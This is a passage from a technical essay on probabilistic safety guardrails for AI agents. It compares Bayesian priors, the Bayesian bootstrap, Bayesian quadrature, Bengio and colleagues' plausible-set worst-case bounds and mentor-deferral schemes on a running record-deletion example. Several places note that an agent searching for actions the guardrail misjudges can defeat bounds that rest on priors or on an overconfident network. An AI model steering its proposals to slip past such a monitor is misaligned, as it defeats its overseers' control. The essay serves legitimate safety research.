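Under the Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior, most actions are almost harmless and a few are quite dangerous, with about 18% above the threshold. Both rules then allow the deletion. Both refuse it under Beta(2, 2), which mildly favours middle values of μ.

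The uniform prior starts with an average harm probability of one half, which is absurdly high for deleting old records, even though the prior looks neutral. With this prior, the mean rule allows the deletion only after 98 harmless draws, and the quantile rule only after 298. With Beta(0.1, 9.9), the mean rule would allow the deletion without drawing any hypotheses, because the prior mean equals the threshold.

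A designer could fit the prior to the harm probabilities of past actions. This is reasonable as long as new actions resemble the old ones, but an agent that searches for actions the guardrail misjudges will propose ones that don't. If no single prior is trustworthy, the guardrail can apply several and use the worst result. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty in machine learning, can reduce a distribution over probabilities to its mean or apply a worst-case rule.

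A third option is to choose the prior so that the quantile has a frequency guarantee. The limiting prior Beta(1, 0), which corresponds to one imaginary harmful draw, provides this guarantee. After 100 harmless draws, its 95% quantile is 0.0295, which is exactly the upper confidence bound for a sample with no harm and a ceiling of 1.

### The Bayesian bootstrap

The Beta distribution works because each ordinary draw is either harmful or harmless. Weighted harm can take many values, so the guardrail must model uncertainty about its whole distribution.

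Donald Rubin's Bayesian bootstrap, from 1981, keeps the observed values fixed and treats their probabilities as unknown. As *Bayesian Bootstrap Inference for the ROC Surface* (2018) explains, Rubin's prior is so diffuse that, after n observations, every set of n probabilities adding up to 1 is equally likely. The guardrail draws such a set at random, averages the observed weighted harms with those probabilities, and repeats this several thousand times. These averages form its belief about μ. The ordinary bootstrap resamples the data instead, so its probabilities can only be multiples of 1/n.

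For the typical sample of 100 draws from the skewed sampler, ten of them dangerous, the Bayesian bootstrap gives a mean of 0.004 and a 95% quantile of 0.0061. Gaffke's confidence bound for the same sample was 0.0065.

The method's weakness is that it gives no probability to a value the sampler has never drawn. *Bayesian Bootstraps for Massive Data* (2017) lists this restriction to the observed data among the method's known properties. If all the draws are harmless, the bound is zero, as with the ordinary bootstrap. In a typical sample of 1,000 draws from the billing-system example, the 95% quantile is about 0.0046, while μ is 0.024.

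A better prior can give some probability to unseen values. *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping* (2026) starts from a Dirichlet process, which combines a guess at the whole distribution with the number of observations the guess counts as. Rubin's method is the limit in which that number is zero. If the guess puts all its probability on the ceiling b and counts as one observation, the random probabilities cover the n real values and one imaginary value at b. This is exactly Gaffke's procedure, so Gaffke's bound is also a Bayesian quantile, with a deliberately pessimistic prior.

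The paper also shows that, for smooth quantities, its method, Rubin's, the ordinary bootstrap and the usual normal approximation agree to a first approximation in large samples. A guardrail may need very large samples before this agreement helps, as the billing-system example shows.

### O'Hagan's objection to sampling weights

The Bayesian bootstrap takes weighted harm as its data, so its result depends on the probability with which the sampler drew each hypothesis. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan argued in "Monte Carlo is fundamentally unsound" (1987) that such probabilities should not affect the result. *Bayesian Monte Carlo* (Rasmussen and Ghahramani, 2002) sets out two objections from O'Hagan's paper.

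The same information can produce different estimates. Suppose the guardrail has examined ten hypotheses, one of which is dangerous. If its sampler draws dangerous hypotheses 10% of the time, the estimate of μ is 0.004. If the sampler draws them 20% of the time, the same ten hypotheses give 0.002. This conflicts with the likelihood principle, which holds that data should affect conclusions only through how probable each possible truth makes the data.

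The other objection is that averaging ignores which hypotheses the guardrail has examined. Drawing the same hypothesis twice provides no new information about harm, but the average counts it twice. For example, the clipped estimate described earlier gave an upper bound of 0.008 even though the sample included the billing hypothesis. That hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.02, and harm is certain if it is true, so μ must be at least 0.02.

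Debabrata Basu, another critic, made a similar point with an example about elephants, which Datta and Polson (2026) retell in *Inverse Probability Weighting*. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing one. The circus statistician's plan picks Sambo, an elephant of typical size, 99% of the time. If it picks Jumbo, the largest, the weighted estimate of the herd's total is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The billing hypothesis has the same effect in small samples. If it appears once in ten draws, the estimated harm probability is about 20.

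### Bayesian quadrature

O'Hagan's alternative was to model h, the function being averaged. In Bayesian quadrature, the guardrail starts with a prior over the values of h at all hypotheses, updates it with the values at the hypotheses examined so far, and derives a posterior for μ.

The usual model is a Gaussian process, in which the values of h at any set of hypotheses have a joint normal distribution. The designer chooses a prior mean m and a covariance function, which describes how strongly the harm under one hypothesis predicts the harm under another. After the guardrail has evaluated n hypotheses, its belief about μ is normal, with

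mean = m + zᵀK⁻¹(h − m)

variance = v − zᵀK⁻¹z.

Here h lists the harm probabilities of the evaluated hypotheses, and K is the table of covariances between those hypotheses. The list z gives each evaluated hypothesis's average covariance with hypotheses drawn from the posterior, and v is the average covariance between two independent posterior draws. The formulas don't use the sampler's probabilities, and drawing the same hypothesis again doesn't change the result.

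In the billing-system example, suppose the guardrail has evaluated both of the other groups but has only the posterior probability of the billing hypothesis, 0.02. Then μ is 0.004 plus 0.02 times the unknown harm probability. Suppose the prior for that unknown has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the model treats the billing hypothesis as unrelated to the others, the expected μ is 0.006 and the 95% quantile is 0.016. If the model gives it a correlation of 0.5 with the dangerous hypotheses, the expected μ is 0.013 and the quantile is 0.022. The guardrail now refuses under either rule, because the estimate uses information about similar dangers. Both quantiles are still below the true value of 0.024, because the prior made a harm probability of 1 unlikely.

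Rasmussen and Ghahramani tested the method by averaging a smooth one-dimensional function, repeating the experiment up to 2,048 times. With more than about ten evaluations, the error fell much faster than with simple averaging and became smaller than that of even the theoretically best importance sampler. With fewer evaluations, the method was sometimes badly wrong. The few points happened to look smoother than the real function, so the fitted model gave a variance that was far too small. In another test, the model sometimes gave negative estimates for a quantity that can't be negative.

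Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026) stress in their survey *Bayesian Quadrature* that this variance comes from the prior and is entirely different from the sample variance in Monte Carlo. For given covariance settings, it depends only on which hypotheses the guardrail has examined, not on the harm values found, so a poorly chosen covariance function gives a misleading error bar.

The method's computation also grows with the cube of the number of evaluations, and z and v have simple formulas only for certain combinations of covariance function and distribution. Mahsereci and Karvonen describe the typical application as a few evaluations of a low-dimensional function. For a guardrail, z requires an average over the whole posterior, which may be as hard to compute as μ. The method is most promising when drawing hypotheses takes little compute but working out the harm under each one is slow, such as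 when it requires a long simulation. The guardrail could then approximate z with many draws and evaluate the harm only for the most informative hypotheses.

The sampler still matters for finding those hypotheses. *Rate-Optimal Randomised Kernel Quadrature* (2026) notes that the accuracy of Bayesian quadrature depends critically on the distribution from which the evaluation points are drawn. Owen (2019), in *Comment*, doubts that the method can often compete with ordinary Monte Carlo, which takes little computation and has reliable error estimates thanks to the central limit theorem. But Owen sees a stronger case for it when evaluations are extremely resource-intensive or the values are so skewed that the theorem doesn't give reliable error estimates. Values are often this skewed when harm is rare.

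Bayesian quadrature belongs to probabilistic numerics, as does the work of Wenger and colleagues on computational uncertainty. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) extends their approach to a wider class of matrix calculations. The paper contrasts that approach with ULISSE, which continues an unfinished calculation for a random number of steps and reweights them so that the answer is correct on average. The choice is much the same for a guardrail, and computational uncertainty fits the expected-loss rule better, because the rule requires the expected value of μ given the one run that took place.

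When a calculation uses many estimates, each may look accurate even though their combined error is large. *When (not) to trust Monte Carlo approximations for hierarchical Bayesian inference* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the variance of the final quantity.

### The Robins and Ritov example

If O'Hagan is right, a Bayesian should ignore the sampler's probabilities. James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published an example in 1997 in which ignoring them leads to very bad estimates. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) describes a version of it.

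The aim is to estimate what share of a population has some condition. Each person comes with a very detailed description x, perhaps 100,000 numbers, and the sample contains 1,000 people. Testing is expensive, so a biased coin decides whether to test each person. The researchers choose the probability of testing, e(x), which may depend on the description in a complicated way but is never below some floor f. The weighted estimate adds up 1/e(x) for everyone who tests positive and divides by the sample size. By Hoeffding's inequality, it is within

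√( ln(2/δ) / (2nf²) )

of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 people, a floor of one half and a δ of 0.05, the margin is 0.086, however the condition is related to the description.

A Bayesian would start with a belief about θ(x), the probability that a person with description x has the condition. The testing probabilities e(x) are known constants, so they cancel when the Bayesian updates this belief. The data then provide some information about θ at the tested descriptions and almost none elsewhere, and a thousand points are very few in a space with 100,000 dimensions. Robins and Ritov proved that an estimator that ignores e(x) cannot be uniformly consistent. However large the sample, its estimate will be far from the truth for some populations.

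The trouble arises when the condition and the chance of testing are related. Suppose half the population has a 90% chance of having the condition and a 90% chance of being tested, while both chances are 10% for the other half. The true share is 50%, but 82% of the people tested have the condition, an error that weighting corrects exactly.

A skewed sampler is designed to create such a relationship. In the running example, the unweighted average harm over the draws is 0.08, twenty times μ. Bayesian quadrature avoids this error because it averages its model of h over the posterior. But the model has to be accurate for hypotheses the guardrail has not examined, which is the hard part of the Robins and Ritov example.

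### Bayesian replies

The economist Christopher Sims defended the Bayesian side. One suggestion was to assume that θ is smooth, so that each tested person provides information about similar people. Robins and Wasserman answer that in very high dimensions θ would have to be extremely smooth for this to work, and that assuming so would introduce a large bias. Another suggestion was to discard the original data, keep only the weighted results, and build a Bayesian model of those. A guardrail does this when it applies the Bayesian bootstrap to weighted harm. Robins and Wasserman agree that this method works, and that a prior linking θ to the testing probabilities does too. But they call both methods "frequentist pursuit" because they consider them Bayesian only in form.

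Longhai Li proposed a simpler model in 2010, in which all the values of θ come from one common distribution. Its estimate is close to the plain share of positive results among the people tested. Datta and Polson compared the estimators on samples of 100 from a population with 1,000 kinds of people. When testing was unrelated to the condition, the weighted estimate had a mean squared error three to eight times that of Li's estimate. But they also show that Li's estimate converges to the wrong value when testing and the condition are related. In the population with two halves, that value would be 82%. They cite Antonio Linero's criticism that innocent-looking priors of this kind amount to assuming in advance that there is little selection bias.

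Sims and Jayanta Ghosh each proposed a compromise that groups people with similar testing probabilities. In Datta and Polson's simulations, Ghosh's version performed well whether or not testing was related to the condition, and it was the most accurate method when the two were related.

Grouping by weight also suits a guardrail. In a typical billing-system sample, the groups the guardrail has drawn account for about 0.98 of the posterior, leaving 0.02 for hypotheses it has never drawn. If it puts a uniform prior, with mean 0.5, on the average harm probability of this unseen group, the expected μ is about 0.004 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.014, so it refuses even under the mean rule. This estimate is less pessimistic than the no-harm bound, which counts all the missing probability as certain harm. Like that bound, it needs exact weights, and the missing share is a noisy estimate.

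### Credible bounds and confidence bounds

The upper quantile of a belief is called a credible bound. A 95% credible bound means that, given the prior and the observed draws, μ is below the bound with 95% probability. A 95% confidence bound means that, for any fixed μ, at most 5% of samples give a bound below μ. The two can be almost identical. With a uniform prior and 100 harmless draws, the credible bound is 0.0292 and the confidence bound is 0.0295.

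With the Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior, the credible and confidence bounds are far apart. For the more dangerous deletion (μ = 0.012), all 100 ordinary draws are harmless 30% of the time, and in those cases the credible bound is 0.0053 and the guardrail allows the deletion. The error rate for this action is therefore 30% instead of 5%. With the confidence bound, the guardrail never makes this mistake, but it would also refuse the safe deletion, because it takes at least 299 ordinary draws to bring the bound below 0.01.

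The credible bound is still valid if the harm probabilities of proposed actions follow the Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, because only 5% of the actions with 100 harmless draws then have a μ above 0.0053. The dangerous deletion is among that 5%. But the bound stops being valid if an agent learns to propose mostly actions like it. The confidence bound doesn't depend on the mix of actions, so it still holds for each action, as long as the agent chooses the action without knowing how the draws will turn out.

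A prior that seems sensible for other purposes can also make credible bounds fail. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues show that a prior chosen to learn a whole high-dimensional function as quickly as possible can give very poor estimates of a single number calculated from it. Similarly, a guardrail's model of h could be accurate for nearly every hypothesis but wrong about the few that determine μ. Its posterior for μ would then be narrow and centred on the wrong value.

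Designers can test for some of these failures by computing credible bounds from 100 draws for many actions, estimating μ for the same actions with perhaps a million draws, and checking how often the estimate exceeds the bound. The fraction should be close to 5% overall, and calculating it separately for the most dangerous actions would show whether the prior is too optimistic about them. The test can't reveal a hypothesis that both samples miss.

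## Taking the worst case over plausible hypotheses

The bounds so far are on μ, the harm probability averaged over hypotheses. Only one hypothesis is true, and its harm probability may be far higher than μ. In the running example μ is 0.004, but if the records are the only copy, deleting them does harm with probability 0.8. We could not learn this from the exact value of μ or from a high quantile of a belief about μ.

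Bengio and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but it is not known which. Averaging the members' harm probabilities is like taking a vote, and the correct member may be in the minority. The highest harm probability on the committee is always at least as high as the correct member's.

Taking the worst case over every conceivable hypothesis would be useless, because under some of them any action is a disaster. The guardrail has to exclude hypotheses that the evidence has made implausible while keeping the true one. The paper, which Bengio and colleagues published in final form in 2025, gives conditions under which this works. Its theorems concern observations of the world and assume that the guardrail has the exact posterior, so they don't cover the additional errors from sampling hypotheses.

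### When observations are independent

Suppose first that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Suppose also that there are countably many hypotheses, that no two make the same predictions, and that the true hypothesis, τ*, has a prior probability above zero. A 1949 theorem of Joseph Doob then implies that the posterior probability of τ* tends to 1, so after enough observations τ* has a higher posterior probability than any other hypothesis.

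From then on, the guardrail can find the hypothesis with the largest product π(τ)h(τ), call it τ′, and use h(τ′) as its upper bound. The proof is one line:

π(τ*)h(τ′) ≥ π(τ′)h(τ′) ≥ π(τ*)h(τ*).

The first inequality holds because τ* has the highest posterior probability, and the second because τ′ has the largest product. Dividing by π(τ*) gives h(τ′) ≥ h(τ*).

The theorem does not give the number of observations needed. With each observation, the log-odds of τ* against a rival grow on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, so similar hypotheses take many observations to separate. In the running example, with each group treated as a single hypothesis, the odds are 199 to 1 against the dangerous one. If it were true and each observation raised its log-odds by 0.05 on average, it would take about 106 observations to reach even odds.

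The rule is also fragile. In the example, the product is 0 for the harmless hypothesis and 0.004 for the dangerous one, so the bound is 0.8 and the guardrail refuses. If the harm probability under the harmless hypothesis were 0.005 instead of 0, its product would be 0.00498, which is larger than 0.004. The bound would then drop to 0.005 and the guardrail would allow the deletion, even though the only change was to make one hypothesis more dangerous.

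### The plausible set

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it sees depends on its earlier actions. The paper's main result drops the independence assumption and also allows several hypotheses to make identical predictions.

This approach relies on a set of plausible hypotheses, whose size depends on a number α between 0 and 1. The hypotheses are ordered from highest to lowest posterior probability. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its posterior probability is at least α times the sum of its own probability and those of all the hypotheses before it. With α = 1, only the top hypothesis belongs. A smaller α admits more hypotheses, but the set is always finite. For example, if α is 0.00005 and the top hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.995, the set has at most 101 members. If the top hypothesis has a posterior probability of only 0.01, the set could have about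 92,000 members.

The guardrail uses the highest harm probability in the set as its bound. Let p₀ be the prior probability of the true hypothesis. Proposition 4.5 of the paper states that if α is below δp₀, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

h(τ*) ≤ the highest h(τ) in the plausible set,

for every action and after every number of observations. Here δ is a probability over the data, not over the sampler's draws, and it covers the guardrail's whole period of use. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail misjudges therefore gains nothing, provided that the posterior is exact and the hypotheses also describe how the agent's choices affect the data. The credible bounds of the previous section lacked this protection.

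The proof shows that the true hypothesis rarely loses most of its probability. Let W be 1/π(τ*), and suppose the next observation z has probability P*(z) under the true hypothesis and P(z|τ) under hypothesis τ. Bayes' rule multiplies W by

Σ π(τ) P(z|τ) / P*(z), summed over all hypotheses τ.

Since z comes from the true hypothesis, the average of this factor weights each z by P*(z), which cancels the denominator and leaves a sum of probabilities that is at most 1. W therefore never grows on average, like the gambler's wealth in the betting bounds. By Ville's inequality, the probability that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. W starts at 1/p₀, so with probability at least 1 − δ the posterior probability of τ* is always above δp₀, and therefore above α. Because the running total is never more than 1, τ* is then in the set.

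Bengio and colleagues adapted this argument from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which uses it for an AI that imitates a demonstrator and keeps a set of plausible models of that person. They also show that the limit on W is nearly as tight as possible. Suppose the dangerous hypothesis is true and has a prior probability of 0.001. Someone searches for other systems that use the records. The search is certain to find nothing if the records are duplicates and has a 5% chance of finding nothing if they are not. If it finds nothing, the posterior probability of the dangerous hypothesis falls to just over 0.00005, and it stays there if no later evidence can tell the hypotheses apart. The average harm probability is then 0.00004, and a guardrail that used this average would allow the deletion.

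### The average and the worst case compared

In the running example, if the prior probability of the truth is 0.001 and δ is 0.05, then α must be below 0.00005. The dangerous hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.005, a hundred times what it needs to be in the set, so the bound is 0.8 and the guardrail refuses. It would keep refusing until new evidence made the dangerous hypothesis about a hundred times less probable.

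The paper also gives a weaker bound, Proposition 4.3, which needs no plausible set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the truth is at least δp₀, so

h(τ*) ≤ (largest π(τ)h(τ)) / (δp₀).

In the example this is 0.004/0.00005, or 80, which says nothing.

The table shows how the rules respond to a small change in the harmless hypothesis.

| Rule | Harmless hypothesis gives 0 | Harmless hypothesis gives 0.005 |
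|---|---|---|
| Average, μ | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Hypothesis with the largest product | 0.8 | 0.005 |
| Plausible set, α just below 0.00005 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Plausible set, α = 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Weaker bound | 80 | about 100 |

With α = 0.01, the dangerous hypothesis is no longer in the set, and the "worst case" is lower than the average. A worst-case rule is more cautious than an average only if α is small enough.

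The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the hypotheses. If the dangerous group consisted of 1,000 hypotheses, each with a posterior probability of 0.000005, none would be in the set at α = 0.00005, and the bound would be 0 even though the average would still be 0.004. The theorem remains correct, because each of these hypotheses would also have a much smaller prior probability and so require a much smaller α. But if the designer thinks of "the records are the only copy" as one hypothesis and the guardrail represents it as a thousand, the designer would set α too high.

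If the posterior probabilities are trustworthy, the expected-loss argument of the previous section favours the average. The worst case requires only that the prior give the true hypothesis a probability of at least p₀. This weaker requirement matters most when the data can never distinguish between hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues give the example of one hypothesis that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when harm is recorded. As long as the recording works, both predict the same data, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes, but they disagree about an action that tampers with the records. If the recording hypothesis starts out a thousand times more probable, the average gives tampering a harm probability of only about 0.001. With a small enough α, both hypotheses very probably stay in the set, and the guardrail refuses the first attempt to tamper, provided that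 the true hypothesis counts tampering as harm.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, called arms, to earn rewards. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward was the number of its features that were on a hidden list. Each reward was this average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent knew the features but not the list, so it started with 1,024 equally probable hypotheses about the list. For a δ of 0.05, α would have to be below 0.000049, almost the same as in the running example.

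The bandit exploded, ending the episode, if a reward exceeded a limit set at roughly the average reward expected from the best arm. Pulling an arm whose average reward was exactly at the limit therefore caused an explosion half the time. This made high rewards dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. The agent chose arms at random but favoured those with higher expected rewards. An episode lasted up to 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm.

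The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several values of the threshold C. The first guardrail used the average harm probability, the second used the hypothesis with the largest product, and the third used the plausible set. The fourth used the harm probability under the true hypothesis, which isn't available in practice.

The cheating guardrail had almost no deaths when C was small, but many when C was 0.1. A limit on each action does not limit the total, so 25 actions with a harm probability of 0.1 each cause at least one explosion 93% of the time. The guardrail that used the average had no deaths at small values of C. At larger values it had many, and it generally earned less than the cheating one.

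With the plausible set, the results depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, even with a high C, so there were few deaths and little reward. When it was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. Raising α increased rewards up to a point, but at C = 0.1 early deaths eventually reduced them. With middling values of α, the results were similar to those of the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The largest-product rule was about as cautious as the plausible set with a low α, although its assumptions of independent data and distinct hypotheses don't hold in the bandit.

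So the experiment does not show that taking the worst case gives a better tradeoff between safety and reward than taking the average. The worst case comes with a guarantee, but only at values of α where the guardrail blocked nearly everything.

A further test measured how often the plausible-set bound was at least as high as the true harm probability, using an agent that chose arms uniformly at random and never died. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which falls to zero at an α of about 0.001. At larger α, the actual frequency was well above the guarantee. But for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, the bound was usually too low when α was large. The good overall figure came from less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less. A designer who checks a guardrail by its success rate over all actions could miss these failures on dangerous ones.

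### Adding the sampling error

With 1,024 hypotheses, a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. A realistic guardrail has to look for the worst plausible hypothesis among those it samples. The highest harm probability in a sample can't exceed the highest in the whole set, so any sampling error makes the action look safer. Concentration inequalities don't correct this error because they apply to averages. The largest value in a sample places no limit on the values outside it.

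In one respect, the maximum is easier to estimate than the average, because a single dangerous draw gives a bound of 0.8 whatever its importance weight. With ten draws from the skewed sampler, the bound in the running example is 0.8 about 65% of the time and 0 otherwise. With 29 draws, the chance of finding the dangerous hypothesis is just over 95%. A sampler that drew only dangerous hypotheses would be ideal for estimating the maximum, although it made the no-harm bound useless.

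The guarantee also doesn't require finding the very worst hypothesis. It is enough to draw the true one, or any plausible one that predicts at least as much harm. If each draw has a probability of at least q* of being the true hypothesis, n draws all miss it with probability at most (1 − q*)ⁿ. The bound can now fail because misleading data pushed the truth out of the plausible set or because the sampler missed it, and the two probabilities add:

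probability that the bound is too low ≤ δ(data) + δ(draws),

where δ(draws) is (1 − q*)ⁿ.

To keep the total at 0.05, a designer could allow 0.025 for each. If the truth has a prior probability of 0.001, α must then be below 0.000025, and the truth's posterior probability may be nearly that low. Sampling from the posterior would take about 148,000 draws to find such a hypothesis with probability 0.975. A sampler that drew it twenty times as often would need about 7,400.

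But the factor of twenty has to hold for the true hypothesis, which means its importance weight can be at most 0.05. The sampler rarely draws the billing hypothesis, so meeting this condition for it would take about 37,000 draws.

Sampling failures also accumulate across actions, because the guardrail usually draws a new sample for each action, whereas one δ(data) covers them all. Keeping the total probability of a sampling failure at 0.025 over 1,000 actions means allowing each action only 0.000025. This takes a little under three times as many draws per action as allowing each one 0.025, since the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the error rate.

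Adding failure probabilities in the same way links the upper confidence bounds on μ to the true hypothesis. The largest product π(τ)h(τ) is at most μ, so the weaker bound implies that h(τ*) is at most μ/(δp₀). With the figures above and a δ(data) of 0.05, a guardrail would have to show that μ is at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ to conclude that the true harm probability is at most 0.01. If the ceiling on weighted harm is 0.04, this takes about 240,000 draws with no harmful ones. Adding a 5% error rate for the draws to δ(data) gives a total failure probability of 10%.

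Deciding which sampled hypotheses belong to the plausible set introduces another error. The posterior's unknown constant doesn't matter, because it cancels when the guardrail compares a hypothesis with the running total. If the guardrail has not found all the more probable hypotheses, its running total is too low and it admits some that don't belong, which errs on the side of caution. But a neural network's estimates of the posterior can be too high or too low. If its estimate for the true hypothesis is five times too low relative to the others, the true hypothesis may drop out of the set. Dividing α by five would allow for errors of that size, but it would also enlarge the set and lead to more refusals.

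Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. They suggest training a network to propose cautious hypotheses, for instance by sampling at a low temperature, which concentrates the draws on the highest-scoring candidates. They leave the method for future work.

### If no hypothesis is true

All these guarantees require the true hypothesis to be on the list, and the designer must know a lower limit on its prior probability to choose α. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior may never settle if the true hypothesis is missing. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses with any prior probability are that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. After 10,000 tosses, an excess of 100 heads over tails is not unusual, yet it makes the first hypothesis more than 10¹⁷ times as probable as the second. Later tosses will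 reverse this infinitely often.

According to the paper, the posterior still concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth when the data are independent. This provides only limited assurance for a guardrail, because a hypothesis can predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about a rare harm.

Another reply is to use a very broad prior. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) considers all world-models that a computer program can approximate. This class is so large that it is fairly safe to assume it contains the truth. But a broad prior gives each hypothesis very little probability. If the prior halves with each bit of description and the true hypothesis takes 100 bits, p₀ is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and α must be below 4 × 10⁻³² for a δ of 0.05. The plausible set would then include very implausible hypotheses.

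A third possibility, which the 2024 paper lists as an open problem, is to work with partial hypotheses, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong. No single hypothesis would then have to describe the whole world correctly.

### Hypotheses that evidence never removes

The paper places no limit on how many safe actions the worst-case rule refuses. Bengio and colleagues concede that some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. One might be that deleting certain records causes a disaster. Until somebody deletes them, this hypothesis may predict the same observations as the truth, so its probability relative to the truth does not change. If it starts in the plausible set, the guardrail may refuse the deletion forever and never get the evidence that would show it to be safe.

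They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in the work of Cohen and Hutter. Cohen and Hutter's agent considers the most probable world-models, adding them until their combined posterior probability reaches β, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. When a mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent tends to let the mentor act. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring tends to zero. For a suitable class of events, a large enough β also makes it very unlikely that the agent is ever the first to cause a given event.

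This remedy does not transfer directly to a guardrail. The proof works because the leading world-models converge on the same predictions about the consequences of actions the agent and mentor actually take, but their predictions can still differ for an action that neither ever takes. β also matters as much as α. In the running example, a β of 0.95 includes only the harmless hypothesis, and including the dangerous one requires a β of at least 0.995.

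*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* also limits how long a worst-case prediction can stay far from the truth. It bounds the total squared gap between the true probabilities and the lowest ones among the plausible models, and this bound is proportional to α⁻³(24/p₀ + 12). With α = 0.00005 and p₀ = 0.001, this factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷, too large for practical use.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, consider the 2020 agent more complicated than necessary, partly because it takes a worst case over world-models. They also point out that its proofs give no rate at which it catches up with the mentor, and that its safety bound is looser because it depends on the environment's complexity.

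Their alternative averages over world-models but gives the agent a prior that allows for a reward of −L, even though real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value is −1 or below. In the simplest case, where the reward is either 1 forever or −L forever, this happens when the probability of the bad outcome is at least 2/(L + 1). An L of 199 corresponds to a harm threshold of 0.01.

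Unlike the 2024 guardrail, this agent has a limit on its caution. The expected number of steps on which it defers for safety is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/p₀),

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward, and p₀ is again the prior probability of the truth. With L = 199, γ = 0.99 and p₀ = 0.001, the limit is about 137,000 steps over an unlimited lifetime. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly, and that it can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it misses some harmless actions that no mentor would try. It also has to be the agent that acts, whereas a guardrail has to judge the proposals of an agent built by other methods.

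### Errors in the posterior

The 2024 paper also does not resolve how to correct for the network's own errors. In a summary of the work, Bengio replies that more computation can bring these errors toward zero, so this kind of safety could improve as computers do. This claim describes the limit as computation grows without bound and does not give the error for a network of a given size.

The 2025 plan by Bengio and colleagues keeps worst-case bounds as a short-term goal. They propose fine-tuning an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses and using it to estimate probabilistic bounds over worst-case scenarios.

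The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues uses a margin to allow for approximation error and does not take a maximum over hypotheses. The paper argues that large errors become rare as training continues, but concedes that any network with finite training may be overconfident on some unusual questions. An agent that searches for such questions could make them common.

In this design, even a perfect network would give only the average over hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee relative to the posterior, not to the true state of the world. They assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total added risk acceptable.

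## Acting, refusing or sampling more

If the upper bound is above the threshold, either the action is dangerous or the sample is too small to tell. After ten harmless draws in the running example, the bound was 0.0104, and one more harmless draw would have brought it below 0.01. Instead of refusing immediately, a guardrail can therefore draw more hypotheses and recompute the bound, but it then needs a bound that remains valid when the decision to stop depends on the draws so far.

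### The procedure

The designer first fixes the harm threshold C, the error rate δ, a batch size and a sampling budget. For each proposed action, the guardrail then follows these steps:

1. Draw a batch of hypotheses and add it to the earlier draws for this action.
2. Compute an upper bound U and a lower bound L on μ.
3. If U is at most C, allow the action.
4. If L is above C, refuse it.
5. Otherwise, return to step 1 if the budget permits another batch.
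6. If the budget has run out, refuse the action or pass the decision to a person.

Safety depends only on the upper bound U. An action with μ above C can pass only if U falls below μ at some check. An error in the lower bound L leads to a needless refusal, so L can have a separate and looser error rate. L is used to save computation on clearly dangerous actions.

L needs no error rate if the weights are exact. The guardrail then has the values of π(τ) and h(τ) for every hypothesis it has drawn. The sum of π(τ)h(τ) over the distinct hypotheses drawn can't exceed μ, so L can be set to that sum. In the billing-system example, drawing the billing hypothesis once shows that μ is at least 0.02, so the guardrail can refuse immediately.

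Actions near the threshold use up most of the budget. The deletion with a μ of 0.012 is only 0.002 above C, and Hoeffding's margin takes about 5,400 draws to shrink to that size, even with a single check. With a budget of 1,000 draws, the procedure will usually end at step 6.

The error rate δ needs as much thought as the threshold C. An action that is certain to cause harm may still pass with probability up to δ. The probability that a given action passes and then causes harm is at most C or δ, whichever is larger. With a C of 0.01 and a δ of 0.05, this limit is 5%. Real bounds seldom fail that often on very dangerous actions, but a designer who wants a guarantee of 1% must also lower δ to 0.01, which makes Hoeffding's margin 24% wider.

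*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar procedure on multiple-choice questions. Three language models debate each question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system uses similar past debates to compute a lower bound on the probability that the current answer is correct. If the bound is high enough, the system gives the answer. Otherwise it continues the debate, or hands the question to a person if no rounds remain.

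On the datasets where the system acted often enough to be useful, it answered up to 84% of questions itself, and its error rate was only 9% to 12% of the limit the designers had set. On harder datasets it mostly deferred. The guarantee depends on similar-looking debates being similarly reliable, and Wang and colleagues offer tests that could refute this assumption but not prove it.

### Why rechecking breaks an ordinary bound

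Suppose the dangerous hypotheses have a total posterior probability of just over 0.0125, so that μ is just above the threshold of 0.01 and the guardrail should refuse. The sampler still draws them 10% of the time, and each dangerous draw now has a weighted harm of 0.1.

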